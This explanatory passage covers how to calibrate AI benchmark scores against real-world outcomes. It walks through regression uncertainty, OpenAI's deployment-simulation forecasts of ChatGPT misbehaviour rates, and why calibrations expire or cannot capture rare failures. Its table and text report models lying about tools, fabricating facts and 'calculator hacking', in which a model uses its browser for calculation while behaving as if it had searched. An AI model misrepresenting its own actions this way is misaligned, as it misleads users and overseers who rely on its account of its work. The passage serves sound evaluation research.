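The 3.18 replaces the usual 1.96 because five models give a poor estimate of the scatter. The 21 is the distance between the new score and the average of the old ones, and the 370 measures the spread of the old scores. If the line predicts 45%, the true result could be from 25% to 65%. With 50 models spread over the same range, the margin would be about 9 points.

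Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the models as independent, and four of METR's five came from Anthropic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Because scores within a family are correlated, it calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Their results also suggest caution even when a line fits well. Capability benchmarks meant to measure different things, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. Field results might therefore rise with a coding score simply because newer models are better at most things. The line would then fail for a model that its developer had tuned to that one benchmark. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, by contrast, often ranked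 the models quite differently, so researchers could not replace one safety test with another and keep the same line.

A regression fitted to very few models can predict badly, as a study at OpenAI shows. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared failure rates on difficult test prompts with the rates of the same misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They fitted a separate line for each type of prohibited content, using only three earlier models, and then predicted the rates for GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, they predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the measured rate was 11.4. GPT-5.4 had not failed any of the test prompts in that category, but it did fail on other prompts from users. For extremist content, none of the three earlier models had failed the test either, so their scores could not show which model was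 worse.

### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened after release

Williams and colleagues used the regression only as a comparison for the method they wanted to test, deployment simulation. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the model's last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations with the new model.

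Simulated conversations look much more like real use than traditional evaluations do. When asked to tell tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples from traditional evaluations.

The table shows the results for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
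|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers expected the rate of this behavior to fall sharply, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

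Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. Even a forecast of no change would correlate well, though, because some categories are always far more common than others.

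The simulation is therefore more fairly compared with a forecast that the previous model's rate will not change, and it did not beat that forecast overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error on the researchers' main measure was slightly worse. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. It had the smaller error in eight of those 11 categories.

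Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, including the software that generated the replies. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation, while they have less control over how people's use of the product changes.

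The researchers registered their forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards without looking at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, and they disclosed both. One correction made the simulation look worse against the previous model's rates, and the other made the regression look better. However, the same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the measured rates. If it misses half of all fabricated facts before and after the release, the forecast and the measured rate can match and both be wrong. An auditor could check this by having people label a sample of the real conversations.

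An outsider without access to private conversations can attempt a rougher version. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were within a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. For the six categories most related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old chats may be good enough for a rough audit of a chatbot, but not of a coding agent.

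OpenAI now publishes some forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially violate the harassment policy. This estimate is specific enough to test, but it leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, which should lower the rate in actual use. A low rate after release would therefore confirm the forecast only if OpenAI measured the model's replies before those safeguards acted on them. OpenAI also warns that its estimates sometimes have significant biases.

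### When a calibration expires

A company's 56% acceptance rate applies only to the model, harness, tasks and reviewers in its study. A new model may need a new study even if it gets the same score, as the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in METR's review showed. A new harness may need one too, because an added instruction to write tidy code, for example, might raise acceptance without changing the pass rate.

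The reviewers can change too. If they become as overstretched as those at the company that He and colleagues studied, a higher acceptance rate may reflect only weaker review.

Training on the benchmark can also weaken the relationship between the score and field results. Suppose the developer's next model was trained on the 400 tasks, and its pass rate rises from 58% to 75%. The old acceptance rates would predict an accepted share of 43%, but the model may be no better at fixing new bugs.

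A correction may stop being valid even if only the test changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier system cards because the policies, graders and datasets have changed. A correction estimated with the old grader should not be applied to scores from the new one, at least until someone has re-scored the old answers with the new grader.

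Misbehaviour rates can drift even when the developer releases no new model. Williams and colleagues found that these rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed some models' instructions during those periods, so not all of the variation was due to users. Whatever the cause, a one-week field study may fall in an unusual week.

### Outcomes too rare to calibrate

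The accepted share is an average over many ordinary cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a fix will destroy customer data. If none of the 200 reviewed fixes does so, the rate could still be as high as 1.5% (roughly three divided by the number of cases). For a company that merges 10,000 such fixes a year, that would mean up to 150 incidents of data loss a year.

Much larger samples can detect rarer behaviours, but they still have a limit. With 100,000 conversations, Sheahan and Carroll had a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once if it occurred in about three of every 100,000. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

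Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the situations in which a failure is likely, then correcting for the oversampling. This could work for known dangers, such as commands that delete files, but it depends on knowing which situations are dangerous and how common they are. When a new model has an ability that earlier ones lacked, old conversations may contain no situation that would reveal how it misuses that ability. Attackers also look for situations that testers missed, so the frequency of a failure in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often attackers could cause it. Evaluators still need adversarial tests for these risks, and should report the results separately instead of turning them into a rate.

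### Whether calibration is out of date on arrival

Sceptics can argue that this work produces a precise answer about a model nobody uses any more. While reviewers judge the fixes and researchers check the statistics, the developer may release another model, as happened with METR's review and the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

Instead of running a large study each time, a company can review a small sample of fixes from every new model and track how the gap changes. Fifty reviews at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours of engineers' time, but a sample that small can miss sizeable changes. If the acceptance rate among passing fixes was 56% in the original 150 reviews, it would have to change by about 16 points in the next 50 for the difference to be statistically significant. Four such studies a year could show a steady trend, though not a modest change from one model to the next.

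OpenAI's results partly support both sides. Assuming that the old rate still held was about as accurate overall as a sophisticated simulation, so an old calibration still has some value. But that assumption did worse in most of the categories where the rate had changed considerably, and nobody could have predicted those categories from the old rate.

A company can therefore keep using its last correction for a while if it widens the margin. Suppose its repeated studies show that acceptance among passes typically changes by 8 points from one model to the next. For a new model with the same pass rate of 58%, the best estimate of the accepted share is still 34%, but the margin grows from 6 points to about 11. If the decision is the same at 23% and at 45%, the company can wait for its next small study. If not, it should pay for a larger study before it relies on the new model.
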